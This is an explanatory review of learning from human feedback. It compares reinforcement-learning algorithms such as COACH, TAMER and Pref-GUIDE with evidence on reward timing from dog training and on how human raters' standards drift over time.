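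Shah and colleagues found another gap between the theorem and the algorithm. The theorem gives less weight to later steps, but COACH weights all its updates equally, as if the discount factor $\gamma$ were 1. In their example, an agent can go right for about 10 points immediately, or left for 4 points followed by 10 more. Going left is better only when $\gamma$ is above 0.6, but COACH's updates favour it at any value of $\gamma$. They conclude that COACH can settle on a poor policy if people give reward or right-or-wrong feedback, though they accept the original argument for advantage feedback. Their version, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$.

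### Crediting earlier actions

A robot may take thirty actions a second, far more than a person can comment on. COACH uses an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions that share in the credit or blame for each signal. At every step, the program shrinks the old record by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, then adds the latest action:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

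The choice of $\lambda$ determines how long an action keeps its credit. If the robot acts every 33 milliseconds and $\lambda$ is 0.95, an action keeps about a fifth of its credit after one second. With $\lambda = 0.9999$, it keeps about 83% after a full minute. COACH can maintain several traces at once, so a trainer can use one kind of reward for what the robot just did and another for a whole sequence of actions. It also shifts each signal back by a fixed interval to allow for the trainer's reaction time.

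### A comparison in simulation

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard reward-maximising algorithm, on a grid of 40 tiles. The agent had to reach a goal worth 5 points while avoiding tiles that each subtracted 1 point. A program acted as the trainer and gave one of three kinds of feedback. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

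| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the task itself | Learned well | Sometimes failed to learn | Poor without traces, reasonable with $\lambda = 0.9$ |
| Fixed signal for each action | Went round in loops | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| Advantage | Still did badly in 14% of runs after 100 attempts | Never improved in 29% of runs | Best of the three |

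Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. COACH was the most versatile, but the simulated trainer knew the agent's policy exactly, which no person does. The comparison also used a simplified version of TAMER, which added each signal to a running total instead of moving its prediction towards the latest signal, so old praise influenced it for longer.

Shah and colleagues later ran a similar test on a ten-by-ten grid with E-COACH. TAMER again had difficulty with advantage feedback, but this time Q-learning seemed to work, although they could not prove that it always would. The feedback and the policy each change in response to the other, so both have to converge together. In 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* still described the relationship between the speed of such changes and the stability of learning as unresolved.

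### Training a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues then used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could move forwards or backwards, turn either way or stay still. The trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a Nintendo Wii controller. The robot learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top:

- **Push-pull:** approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
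- **Hide:** back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far.
- **Ball following:** go to the ball.
- **Alternate:** go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.
- **Cylinder navigation:** go to the cylinder.

Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including time to check that it worked. The algorithm's settings were the same for all five.

For the alternate behaviour, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away from it, and separately taught it to do the same with the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot went back and forth between them.

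To train the robot to navigate to the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball as a lure to lead it there and gave a reward of +4. This reward used the trace with $\lambda = 0.9999$, so it strengthened the whole sequence of turning towards the cylinder, approaching it and stopping. The robot could then find the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two, and it tended to forget earlier behaviours while learning new ones. Its failure with the lure is weak evidence about how feedback should be interpreted. This version of TAMER credited only actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before each signal, so it could not reinforce a long sequence however it interpreted the reward. The forgetting is more relevant to that question, and the researchers built a small task to demonstrate it.

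In this task, the robot had to stay still whenever it could see the ball and move forward when it could see only the cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added together into a large signal, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward.

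For example, suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 5 for staying and 4.5 for moving forward. It stays and gets a reward of 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, its prediction for staying falls to $5 + 0.2 \times (1 - 5) = 4.2$, which is below its prediction for moving forward. The reward was positive, but it made staying less attractive because it was smaller than TAMER had predicted.

A trainer who gradually reduces praise would cause this problem repeatedly. Saying nothing would do less damage, since TAMER ignores silence. COACH avoids the problem because any positive feedback makes an action more likely. But COACH also strengthens an action when the trainer gives a smaller treat to show that the dog has done worse than usual.

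The trainer in these sessions was a co-author who deliberately used diminishing returns and differential feedback. The researchers call the results qualitative and report no success rates or repeated trials. The study therefore shows that an informed person can train a real robot quickly with COACH, but not whether a pet owner could.

### Deep COACH

COACH needed hand-built image features to recognise the ball and the cylinder. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, replaced them with a neural network that learned from images of the video game Minecraft. Their algorithm, Deep COACH, had to work with very few signals, so they made several changes:

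- Before training, part of the network learned to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images of the game, so that it did not have to learn to see from the trainer's feedback.
- The program stored each signal with up to ten steps of preceding behaviour and learned from these stored examples repeatedly.
- A penalty on overconfidence kept the probabilities of the actions close together, so that a few signals could visibly change what the agent did.

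The last change addressed a fault in the original COACH algorithm, which in these tasks sometimes gave one action such a high probability that feedback could no longer shift it. Arumugam and colleagues suspect that this came from linking complex images directly to a handful of actions. Continued praise might also contribute, because a trainer who keeps praising a perfected action makes COACH increasingly likely to choose it, even though the action's advantage is zero.

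Two of the authors trained the agents. In one task, the agent had to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room, and in the other it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 signals. Deep TAMER, the neural-network version of TAMER, also learned to reach the block, but needed many more signals early on before its behaviour changed. In the second task it stopped frequently. Both programs sometimes forgot what they had learned. Deep COACH usually recovered after a few updates, but in some trials Deep TAMER never did. There were only five trials of the first task and three of the second.

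The trainers gave less feedback over time, which Arumugam and colleagues present as further evidence of policy dependence. But much of the early feedback was negative, and a trainer who always judged the same action the same way would also criticise less as the agent made fewer mistakes. Better evidence is that the trainers almost stopped praising the agent once it was walking the circuit correctly. But there were only two trainers, and both knew how the algorithm worked, so they knew it did not need the praise.

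Storing feedback also fits poorly with the algorithm's premise that feedback compares an action with current behaviour. If "good dog" in the first month meant that the detour was better than the dog's habits at the time, that praise may be out of date by the third month. Deep COACH weights each stored example by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the person gave the feedback. This corrects for how often the agent now takes the action, but not for what the trainer would now say about it. If the dog has nearly abandoned the detour, the ratio is small and the old praise has little effect. But if the detour has grown from 30% of walks to 90%, the old praise counts three times as much, even though the detour's advantage over the dog's current behaviour has shrunk.

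### Later evidence on policy dependence

Researchers have been slow to compare how these algorithms perform with ordinary users. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with non-expert trainers to future work. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) does not compare TAMER with COACH in depth because the two expect different kinds of feedback. It also notes that an unrelated method that learns from corrections shares the name COACH. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* suggests that an algorithm could infer which kind of feedback its trainer gives, much as I-SABL infers what silence means.

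People's reactions to robots provide some indirect evidence. In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) recorded the faces of 72 people while they played six games of *Space Invaders* with a robot partner. In the third and fourth games, the robot crossed to the person's side of the screen three times to help. People's faces were more expressive on the first visit than on the last. In a second dataset, 40 people became slightly less expressive as a robot photographer performed 24 actions, although the trend was weak.

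This is consistent with people reacting less to help once they are used to it. But Candon and colleagues measured how much people's faces moved, not whether they approved, and the novelty of playing with a robot may have worn off. They conclude only that a robot should consider the history of an interaction when it interprets a reaction.

People may also compare a learner with a previous learner rather than with its own past behaviour. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), participants rated two robots in turn, giving the first an average of 3.86 and the second 3.35. The researchers suspect that people used the first robot as a baseline for the second. If so, an owner might judge a new puppy against their previous dog. COACH could tolerate this if the comparison shifted all the feedback in a situation equally, but the feedback would no longer measure improvement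 on the puppy's own habits.

The closest later test is in *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), where people scored agents as they learned. The paper suggests that people may reward an agent for "trying" early in training but later expect it to make progress towards the goal. It used an image-recognition network to group similar stretches of behaviour, then checked whether each person had given them similar scores. In tasks that required longer planning and exploration, similar behaviour did not clearly receive similar scores. This inconsistency is a problem for any method that learns to predict the scores, and it fits the idea of a rising standard. But a person who scored carelessly throughout could produce the same result. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to check whether scores for the same behaviour fell as the agent improved.

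## How exact is the timing of human rewards?

Feedback can also look inconsistent because it arrives late. Suppose a dog sits on command, then lies down, and only then gets its biscuit. The owner meant to reward the sit, but the last thing the dog did before eating was lie down. Dogs and programs both have to work out which earlier action a piece of feedback refers to, a problem called credit assignment.

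### How quickly owners respond

Browne (2015), in *The Effects of Delayed Positive Reinforcement on Learning in Dogs*, filmed 15 owners and their dogs, mostly puppies, in beginners' classes at three New Zealand dog clubs. Browne then went through the video in 40-millisecond steps to measure how long each owner took to praise or feed the dog after it sat or lay down on command.

On average, praise came after 0.62 seconds and food after 0.98. When an owner gave both, Browne timed the second from the first. Praise usually came first, so food often reached the dog about 1.6 seconds after it had done what the owner asked. Individual owners' average delay before praise ranged from 0.28 to 1.67 seconds.

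Browne noticed one owner who kept rewarding the wrong behaviour because the dog went from sitting to lying down before the reward came. The dogs in these classes obeyed 958 commands, but their owners gave no praise, food or pat for 553 of them.

In the classes, dogs whose owners praised later obeyed a larger share of commands, which Browne had not expected. Owners of more reliable dogs may make them hold the position for longer before praising them. The films covered 15 owners, with no control over who was slow, so they can't establish whether slow praise does harm.

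### What a one-second delay does

Browne therefore ran an experiment with no human trainer in sight. Each of 60 pet dogs explored a pen containing two boxes that smelled of food. When the dog put its head into the yellow box, it broke an infrared beam, which made a machine beep and drop a piece of food into a dish. The main test of learning was whether the dog made ten responses in a row with no more than five or six seconds between them.

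| When the beep and food came | Dogs that learned | Average time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 min 18 s |
| Both after one second | 5 of 20 (25%) | 24 min 38 s |
| Beep at once, food after one second | 8 of 20 (40%) | 29 min 52 s |

The percentages are consistent with delay hindering learning and an immediate signal partly making up for it. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant ($p = 0.079$), and Browne had assigned dogs according to how the equipment was set up at the time, not at random. Another 51 dogs had dropped out, often because they were distressed or not interested in the food. Among the dogs that learned, those that heard the beep immediately took at least as long as those that heard it late.

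Browne then gave immediate food to the 27 dogs that had failed with delayed food, and 13 of them learned, in less than six minutes on average. Already knowing the pen may have helped them, but they had not learned during about an hour there with delayed food.

The dogs may have had trouble with the one-second delay because of what they did during it. By the time the food dropped, a dog had often taken its head out of the box, so the food followed a different action. One second is also a short time to remember something. Browne notes that rats and pigeons have learned with delays of around 30 seconds, though they were much hungrier than the dogs and had many more sessions.

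### The movement before the reward

Dogs learn from owners who take more than a second to hand over food, which is odd if a second matters this much. Browne suspected that the dogs were responding to something earlier, and filmed 21 owners teaching their dogs new tasks, such as touching the top of a pole with the nose. In 75% of the 287 rewarded responses that could be timed, the owner's first reaction was a body movement, usually a hand going for the food, which came after 0.31 seconds on average. In the most common sequence, the owner moved after 0.32 seconds, spoke after 0.56 and delivered the food after 1.40.

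A hand movement could work like a click, and it predicted food better than praise did. Food followed in 94% of cases where the owner moved first, but in only 69% where the owner spoke first.

This is a plausible explanation, but Browne did not test it. People have to move to hand over food, so a movement before the food is expected. Browne also left out sequences that ended without a reward, so the figures don't show how often a hand moved without a reward following. The study did not measure how well the dogs learned.

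A program that replaces the dog and receives only button presses can't detect the trainer's hand starting to move. If the explanation is right, the program therefore loses the earliest and perhaps most useful part of the signal.

### A computer that trains dogs

A computer can also take the trainer's place. North Carolina State University's *New Tech Uses Hardware, Software to Train Dogs More Efficiently* describes a harness with motion sensors that detect when a dog goes from standing to sitting. The computer then beeps and releases a treat. The university's researchers tuned the system with 16 volunteers and their dogs, and compared it with an expert trainer.

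The system rewarded the right behaviour 96% of the time and the trainer 100%. Their average response times were about the same, but the trainer's varied a lot and the system's hardly varied at all.

The researchers had to trade speed against certainty. A dog that is starting to sit looks much like one that is shifting its weight, and only further sensor readings can tell the two apart. As an invented example, suppose the dog is initially equally likely to be sitting or doing something else, and each reading is independently right 80% of the time. One reading that indicates a sit makes it 80% likely that the dog is sitting, two make it 94% and three make it 98%. Each extra reading makes a mistaken reward less likely but gives the dog more time to do something else. The algorithm often rewarded the wrong posture when it responded immediately, but when the researchers let it run until it was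 completely certain, the treat came too late to be useful for training.

People face the same choice between rewarding early and waiting to be sure. An owner who says "good" as the dog's back legs begin to bend will sometimes praise a dog that never sits down, but if the owner waits, the dog is sometimes already getting up when the praise comes.

It isn't clear whether the computer's consistency matters more than the trainer's extra accuracy, because the comparison didn't measure how well dogs learned from the computer or the trainer, only their timing and accuracy. Consistency does help when the learner is a program, because the program can match feedback that always comes 0.4 seconds late with what happened 0.4 seconds earlier. If the delay varies, knowing its average is much less useful.

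### Whether markers solve the problem

When food is slow to arrive, trainers usually use a marker, a signal such as a click that comes before the food. The strongest evidence against a general benefit from markers comes from three experiments with shelter puppies in *The click is not the trick*, by Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned each puppy to get only food, to hear the made-up word "chee" before the food, or to hear a click before it.

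| Task | Puppies | Result | Average delay before food, by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sit for longer and longer | 89 | Food alone beat the spoken word, with the clicker in between | 2.5 to 3.1 s |
| Touch a cone while the trainer moves further away | 75 | No significant difference | 2.5 to 4.0 s |
| Touch particular blocks in a row of five | 90 | No significant difference | 1.2 to 1.5 s |

The last column matters because a click should help most when food is slow. In the first two tasks, the food took at least two and a half seconds on average to arrive, but the click brought no clear benefit. In the first task, the puppies that got only food waited longest for it and did best. The experiments were only large enough to detect medium or large effects, so they could have missed a small benefit.

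In the detection-dog study by Lazarowski and colleagues, the ball took a similar time to arrive, just over three seconds. The two groups of dogs needed similar numbers of trials in the earlier stages, but the clicker group needed about half as many in the last one, so slow rewards can't be the whole explanation. In that last stage, the trainer had to stay about 2.5 metres from the boxes, and the dog had to sit close to the correct box, face it and hold the position for two seconds.

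In a test after training, dogs trained with the clicker found the odour on 94% of trials and dogs trained without it on 98%, which was not a significant difference. But the clicker group faced the box on 92% of trials, compared with 69% for the other group, and sat about nine centimetres closer. Some dogs trained without the clicker had learned to look up or back away because they expected the ball, and one had started lifting a paw.

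Late rewards may do more harm to the exact form of a behaviour than to whether the animal learns it. A puppy has either touched a cone or it hasn't, so a late reward has little to distort. A dog that must sit, face a box and stay still can get several details wrong while its reward, a thrown ball, is in the air. The evidence comes mainly from one study, with 14 dogs in each group and one professional trainer who knew which method each dog was getting.

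*Comparing trainers' reports of clicker use to the use of clickers* (Feng, Howell and Bennett, 2017) suggests another reason why experiments often find no benefit. It compared the methods used in experiments with advice from 13 trainers, seven books and five websites, and found different standards for deciding when an animal had learned that the click predicts food. Some experimenters may have started training before their animals had learned this. That can't easily explain the contrast between the puppies and the detection dogs, however, because both studies paired the click with the reward 20 times before training began.

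Many of the sources that Feng and colleagues analysed recommended clickers for teaching new behaviours but not for maintaining old ones. They also said that handlers could find the method frustrating to learn and the extra equipment awkward to manage. Feng and other colleagues later asked novice owners to teach their dogs six behaviours at home. Some owners used a clicker and food, and others used food alone. According to Gilchrist and colleagues, owners with clickers found it less challenging to teach their dogs to touch a target with the nose, but ratings for the other five behaviours did not differ. Nobody measured what the dogs had learned, so the trial doesn't show whether a clicker improves a beginner's results.

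A click can also be late. The professional in the detection-dog study clicked about one second after a correct response, slower than the average praise in Browne's beginners' classes. The professional had more to check, including the dog's distance and the direction of its head, so the delay may again reflect the trade-off between speed and certainty. Lazarowski and colleagues warn that badly timed clicks are a common error and can quickly teach an animal the wrong thing.

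Dorey and Cox describe a different use of signals in laboratory research. In some experiments, animals learned better from delayed rewards when a surprising signal followed every response, right or wrong. The signal seems to have made the response easier to remember when the reward came. A designer could similarly separate timing from judgement by having a trainer tap a key at the moment that matters and score that moment afterwards.

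### Feedback that arrives many decisions late

Delay is a bigger problem for a fast robot than for a dog. The TurtleBot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained made a decision every 33 milliseconds. If its trainer takes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to press a button, the robot makes another 6 to 24 decisions before the feedback arrives. Delay is hardly a problem in a slow task such as the virtual-dog experiments, where participants gave feedback after every step and it was obvious which step they meant.

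TAMER spreads each signal over all the decisions made between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier. COACH gives the most credit to the decision made a fixed interval before the signal, and its eligibility trace gives slightly less to each earlier decision.

The table compares TAMER and COACH, using the delays of the owners in Browne's study as a rough guide to how quickly people give rewards. Each percentage is the share of the credit that goes to the decision the trainer had in mind, assuming that TAMER spreads credit evenly over its window and that COACH has a shift of 0.2 seconds and a trace with $\lambda = 0.95$.

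| Delay | Decisions late | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s (a very quick or early press) | 3 | None | None |
| 0.31 s (average body movement) | 9 | 6% | 4% |
| 0.62 s (average praise) | 19 | 6% | 3% |
| 1.67 s (average praise from the slowest owner) | 51 | None | 0.5% |

TAMER handles variation in feedback delay well, but only within its window. COACH has no such cutoff for late feedback, because its trace still gives the right decision some credit. If feedback comes sooner than the fixed shift allows for, however, COACH credits only decisions made before the right one. A designer who doesn't know how quickly the trainer will respond is therefore safer with a short shift.

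A longer trace, like the one MacGlashan and colleagues used to reward a whole sequence, helps when trainers respond slowly but assigns credit less precisely to individual actions.

The TurtleBot learned quickly even though the right decision gets, at best, only a few percent of the credit. One likely reason is that neighbouring decisions tend to be the same. A robot that spends a second turning towards a ball makes the same decision about 30 times, so it matters little which of them gets the credit. Repetition also helps, because the right action comes shortly before almost every reward, while the other actions nearby vary and their credit tends to average out.

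Repetition doesn't help when the same wrong action always follows the right one. Suppose a simulated dog sits and then looks up at its trainer, who wants it to keep looking ahead. The trainer praises 20 sits, but five of the praises arrive late, when the dog is already looking up. If Advise, the algorithm that counts "right" and "wrong" labels, assumes that 80% of labels are correct, it would then put the odds that looking up is right at 1,024 to 1. Advise allows for mistakes but treats them as independent, and these five all have the same cause. TAMER's gradual updates, with $\alpha = 0.2$, would raise the predicted feedback for looking up from 0 to 0.67.

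Treating feedback as a comparison, as COACH does, doesn't prevent this, because COACH still strengthens whatever action the praise falls on. A reward maximiser would pass some value back to the sit, but it would also learn to look up.

The trainer can scold the dog for looking up, but if the dog sat half a second earlier, COACH's trace also punishes the sit nearly half as much. The scolding needs good timing too, and praising the dog sooner would be easier.

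### Rewards for what should happen next

All these methods assume that feedback refers to something the learner has already done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested this assumption in 2006 with a video game called Sophie's Kitchen. Eighteen people taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Participants could drag the mouse at any time to send a reward between −1 and 1, and click on an object to show that the reward was about that object.

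The instructions described these messages as feedback, but for eight of the 18 people, fewer than half of the rewards attached to objects were about the last object Sophie had used. In interviews, many participants said they had been trying to point out which object to use next.

To check this, the researchers looked at rewards people gave for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. Leaving an empty object on the shelf achieves nothing, so a reward for it makes sense only as a suggestion to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 people gave at least one such reward.

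Sophie was a standard reward maximiser and applied every reward to what had just happened. If Sophie had just put down the spoon and a person gave a reward to mean "now take the bowl", Sophie would raise the value it gave to putting down the spoon. TAMER's window and COACH's trace would make the same kind of mistake, since both assign reward only to past actions. Better timing wouldn't help, because the person is rewarding the next action rather than responding late to the last one.

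The game may have encouraged this behaviour. Participants had no other way to tell Sophie what to do, and being able to click on an object invites people to point. Many stopped attaching rewards to objects as training went on, and said in interviews that it didn't seem to work. Despite the misdirected rewards, 17 of the 18 people taught Sophie the task. Animal trainers can use lures, targets and cues to show what should happen next, so they have less need to use rewards for that. Giving people a separate way to guide a program might make their rewards easier to interpret.

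Thomaz and colleagues also found that participants gave more feedback per action as training progressed, at least over the first three quarters of the session. The researchers had expected it to decline, as it did among Cobot's users. In interviews, participants said they gave more once they realised their feedback was helping Sophie learn. How often people give feedback therefore depends partly on whether they think it is working and partly on how well the learner is doing.

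### Judging a finished text

Reaction time hardly matters when a person compares two finished pieces of text. The program stores each text with the judgement, so it knows which text the judgement is about whether the rater takes a second or an hour. The rater also sees the whole text before responding, so they don't have to rush a judgement they are unsure of.

A learner still can't always tell which part of the text led to the judgement. If a 400-word answer is good except for one false figure and the rater prefers the other answer, the learner can't tell from that verdict alone that the figure was the reason. It has to work that out from many other comparisons, and if the fault usually appears alongside something harmless, it faces the same difficulty as the simulated dog. A rater could avoid this by marking the faulty sentence, much as a click marks one moment in a longer performance.

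Stored judgements of text, like stored praise for a dog, can also go out of date if the rater compared the text with what the learner could usually do at the time.

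## Why do trainers' standards change during training?

In March an owner praises a dog for walking around the flowerbed, but in May says nothing when it does the same. The owner may have raised the criterion because the dog can now do better. Or they may be phasing out rewards, have got bored, or react differently from day to day. "Drift" means a change over time in the feedback a person gives to the same behaviour, whatever the cause.

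The cause of the change matters because the dog should respond differently to each one. If the owner has raised the criterion, the dog should look for a better way to earn the reward. If the owner is weaning it off rewards, it should carry on as before. It should ignore silence from a bored owner, and with an inconsistent owner it does best to average over many reactions.

### What each cause predicts

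The table shows how each cause, acting alone, would affect feedback on the detour and on the shortest path, which is the best the dog can do.

| Cause | Sign, for the detour | Size, for the detour | Frequency of feedback | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised criterion | Can go from praise to scolding | Praise shrinks first | Need not fall overall | Full praise |
| Weaning | Stays positive | Smaller | Falls for correct responses only | Less praise |
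| Fatigue or boredom | Stays the same | Same or smaller | Falls for everything, recovers after a rest | Less feedback |
| Inconsistency | Varies, with no trend | Varies | Varies | Varies |

A raised criterion and weaning differ in the feedback given for steps on the shortest path. Ho and colleagues' participants gave smaller rewards for correct steps as a scripted dog improved, which looks more like weaning. But a trainer whose feedback matched the advantage would show both patterns without deciding on either.

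A standard can also rise unintentionally. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that when blue dots became rare, people began to see purple dots as blue. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical requests, and the effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it. A trainer who seldom sees a serious mistake might likewise start treating small ones as serious. Rarity can also have the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that people looking for something rare typically become more reluctant to say they have found it.

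### Falling feedback counts

Trainers often give less feedback as training goes on, as Cobot's users did. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that people training TAMER agents gave far less feedback later in training than early on. This happened in all four versions of the experiment, including two with a competitive element.

Trainers may give less feedback over time because they are weaning the agent off it or because they are tired. A trainer with a fixed standard who mostly comments on mistakes would also give less feedback as the agent makes fewer of them. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) discusses the fall in feedback under the heading of fatigue, along with a tendency to give less positive feedback over time, but a rising standard would also make positive feedback less frequent. The survey separately cites research in which people gave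 more positive feedback when they noticed the agent improving.

In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tested whether the amount of feedback people give depends on what they think it is for. Students watched a TAMER agent play Tetris and pressed one key for good placements and another for bad ones. Of the 57 students in the analysis, 27 knew that the agent was learning from them, and 30 believed they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often throughout, and their agents learned about equally well, although the researchers' main prediction was that students who knew they were teaching would cut back sharply once the agent played reasonably well. A statistical comparison favoured "no difference" in frequency by odds of 4.67 to 1.

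Someone commenting on a recording has no learner to wean, so if weaning were the main reason people press less, the critics should have kept pressing after the teachers slowed down. The result is only mild evidence against weaning in this task, because the instructions told everyone to press a key whenever the agent made a good or bad move, which left little room for a strategy. The researchers compared how often people responded, not whether the same placement earned a lower score later, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people raised their criterion.

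In a second experiment, the researchers told 79 students to give feedback only when they felt it was necessary. Thirty students had an agent that chose a mediocre placement, or even the worst one available, more often the less feedback it had recently received. Another 30 had agents that played badly on a schedule copied from someone else's session, and 19 had agents that always chose the placement the agent rated highest.

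If trainers stop giving feedback because the agent is playing well, they should start again when it plays badly. In the full sample, feedback frequency did not differ significantly between trainers whose agents played badly when neglected and trainers whose agents always played as well as they could. The agents that reacted to neglect also ended up playing worse. The researchers then looked only at people who had trained their agents to clear more than ten lines a game, since an agent that already plays badly can't visibly get worse. Among these people, trainers whose agents reacted to neglect gave more feedback than the others, but this compared 10 people with 16 and reached only $p < 0.1$.

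Knox and colleagues conclude that worse behaviour increases feedback, but this somewhat overstates their evidence. They picked out the successful trainers afterwards, which undoes some of the benefit of assigning people to groups at random. A bored trainer may also pay more attention when the pieces start stacking badly, so even a clear increase in feedback would not have ruled out boredom.

### Leaner rewards for dogs

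Animal trainers sometimes make food scarcer on purpose. Some expect this to speed up learning because they think an animal pays closer attention when it isn't sure of its food. In *Partial rewarding during clicker training does not improve naïve dogs' learning speed*, Cimarelli, Schoesswender and colleagues (2020) tested this on 30 pet dogs. The trainer used shaping to teach each dog to put both front paws on a board. Half the dogs got food after every click. The other half got food after only 60% of clicks, but in slightly larger pieces so that both groups got the same total amount.

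The leaner schedule made no significant difference to learning. Dogs on that schedule needed a median of 32.5 clicks, compared with 39.5 for the others, and individual dogs needed between 8 and 194.

Getting food less often may have affected the dogs' mood. The dogs had already learned that a bowl in one place always held food and a bowl in another never did. After the last training session, the researchers put the bowl in between. The dogs that had been fed less often in training took longer to reach it, which the researchers interpret as pessimism. This finding is fragile, because the groups did not differ significantly once the researchers adjusted for how fast each dog ran to the two familiar places. The trainer also had to check a list after each click to see whether food was due, which may have kept the dogs that were fed less often waiting longer.

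In this trial, a dog that heard a click but got no food still knew that its response had counted. When a trainer raises the criterion, a response that no longer meets it gets neither click nor food. A person with only a reward button can't signal this difference, so a program receives no reward in either case.

The trial tested sparse rewards from the start rather than a gradual withdrawal. Neither group could perfectly predict its rewards, because shaping already withholds rewards that the animal used to earn. There is little other evidence. According to *What's in a Click?*, a review of applied animal training, 85% of studies gave food on a continuous schedule and only 24% used an intermittent one (some used both).

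### Similar behaviour, different scores

To tell whether a person's standard has changed, researchers need that person's scores for the same behaviour at different times, not just a count of button presses. *Pref-GUIDE* comes closer to this than most work on training agents. It uses data from *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), in which 50 adults with no relevant training scored an agent continuously by hovering a mouse over a window. The agent learned to bowl, find treasure in a maze it could only partly see, and chase an opponent through a maze. The data cover five minutes of scoring per person for bowling and ten for each of the other two tasks.

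The GUIDE algorithm adds these scores to the game's own reward. It also trains a model to predict them, so training can continue after the person leaves. This assumes that a score depends only on the situation and the action, although the GUIDE paper says that people's criteria often change.

Most of the 50 people gave dissimilar scores to similar behaviour. *Pref-GUIDE* also took eight clips per task from one participant and matched each with the most similar clip at least 100 steps away. Some of the pairs look almost identical but have very different scores. This mismatch was less obvious in bowling, where less happens on screen.

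This is good evidence that scores were inconsistent, but not that standards rose. *Pref-GUIDE* does not report whether later scores were usually lower, or whether similar clips got closer scores when less time separated them. Timing could also explain some of the inconsistency. GUIDE shifted everyone's scores back by two seconds for bowling and one second for the mazes, based on tests with the researchers themselves, so a slower participant's scores would have been matched to the wrong behaviour. The image-recognition network used to match clips may also have rated two maze views as similar when the agent was acting sensibly in only one of them.

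The remedy in *Pref-GUIDE* works without knowing the cause. Instead of learning to predict scores, the program compares clips from the same five seconds. Each window holds ten clips, which gives 45 pairs, and the program treats a pair as a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the scale. Suppose that a score is the sum of the clip's merit $u$ and the person's general leniency $c$, which changes slowly. Within five seconds $c$ is practically constant, so it cancels:

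$$(u_A + c) - (u_B + c) = u_A - u_B$$

For example, a trainer might at first give 0.6 for exploring and 0.1 for standing still, and later give 0 for exploring and −0.5 for standing still. Exploring scores 0.5 higher than standing still in both periods, but standing still early in the session scores higher than exploring later.

After the human phase, the agents trained for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 in the mazes. With the 15 people who had scored highest on tests of skills such as reaction speed and mental rotation, learning from comparisons beat GUIDE's predicted scores in all three tasks. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE at finding treasure. In a second version, the models trained on all 50 people's feedback voted on each pair. This version did best throughout, and in both mazes it beat a reward that experts had designed.

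One of the paper's control experiments is better evidence of drift than the mismatched clips. When the program compared clips from anywhere in the session, performance dropped noticeably. If people's scores varied only at random, comparing distant clips would work as well as comparing neighbouring ones, so something in the scoring probably changes slowly. The cause could be rising expectations, but it could equally be tiredness or wandering attention. Neighbouring clips also tend to show the agent in much the same place, which makes them easier to compare fairly and could explain some of the drop.

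Some designers already assume that trainers' expectations will rise. The method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) changes its rating categories during training, starting with fine distinctions among poor attempts, because people adjust their standards.

### How much people vary anyway

To recognise drift, researchers need to know how often people contradict themselves when nothing has changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the questions twice in every session, over three to five sessions, and shuffled the layout so that people would not remember them. The 404 people in the analysis departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, more often on the harder questions.

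Some of these people also relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They might have been getting tired or have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

The clearest evidence of a rising standard comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and can vote that both are bad. These people weren't training anything. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on models that had stayed the same. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and between May 2023 and August 2024 their share for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

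Most rival explanations don't fit this pattern well. Random inconsistency would not produce a steady trend. Carelessness would have made people worse at choosing between answers, but in 2024 they picked the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. Fatigue could explain why the same voters grew harsher over time, but not why newcomers' first votes were also harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points per month. Harder questions don't seem to be the reason either, since controlling for the content of the prompts barely changed the trend.

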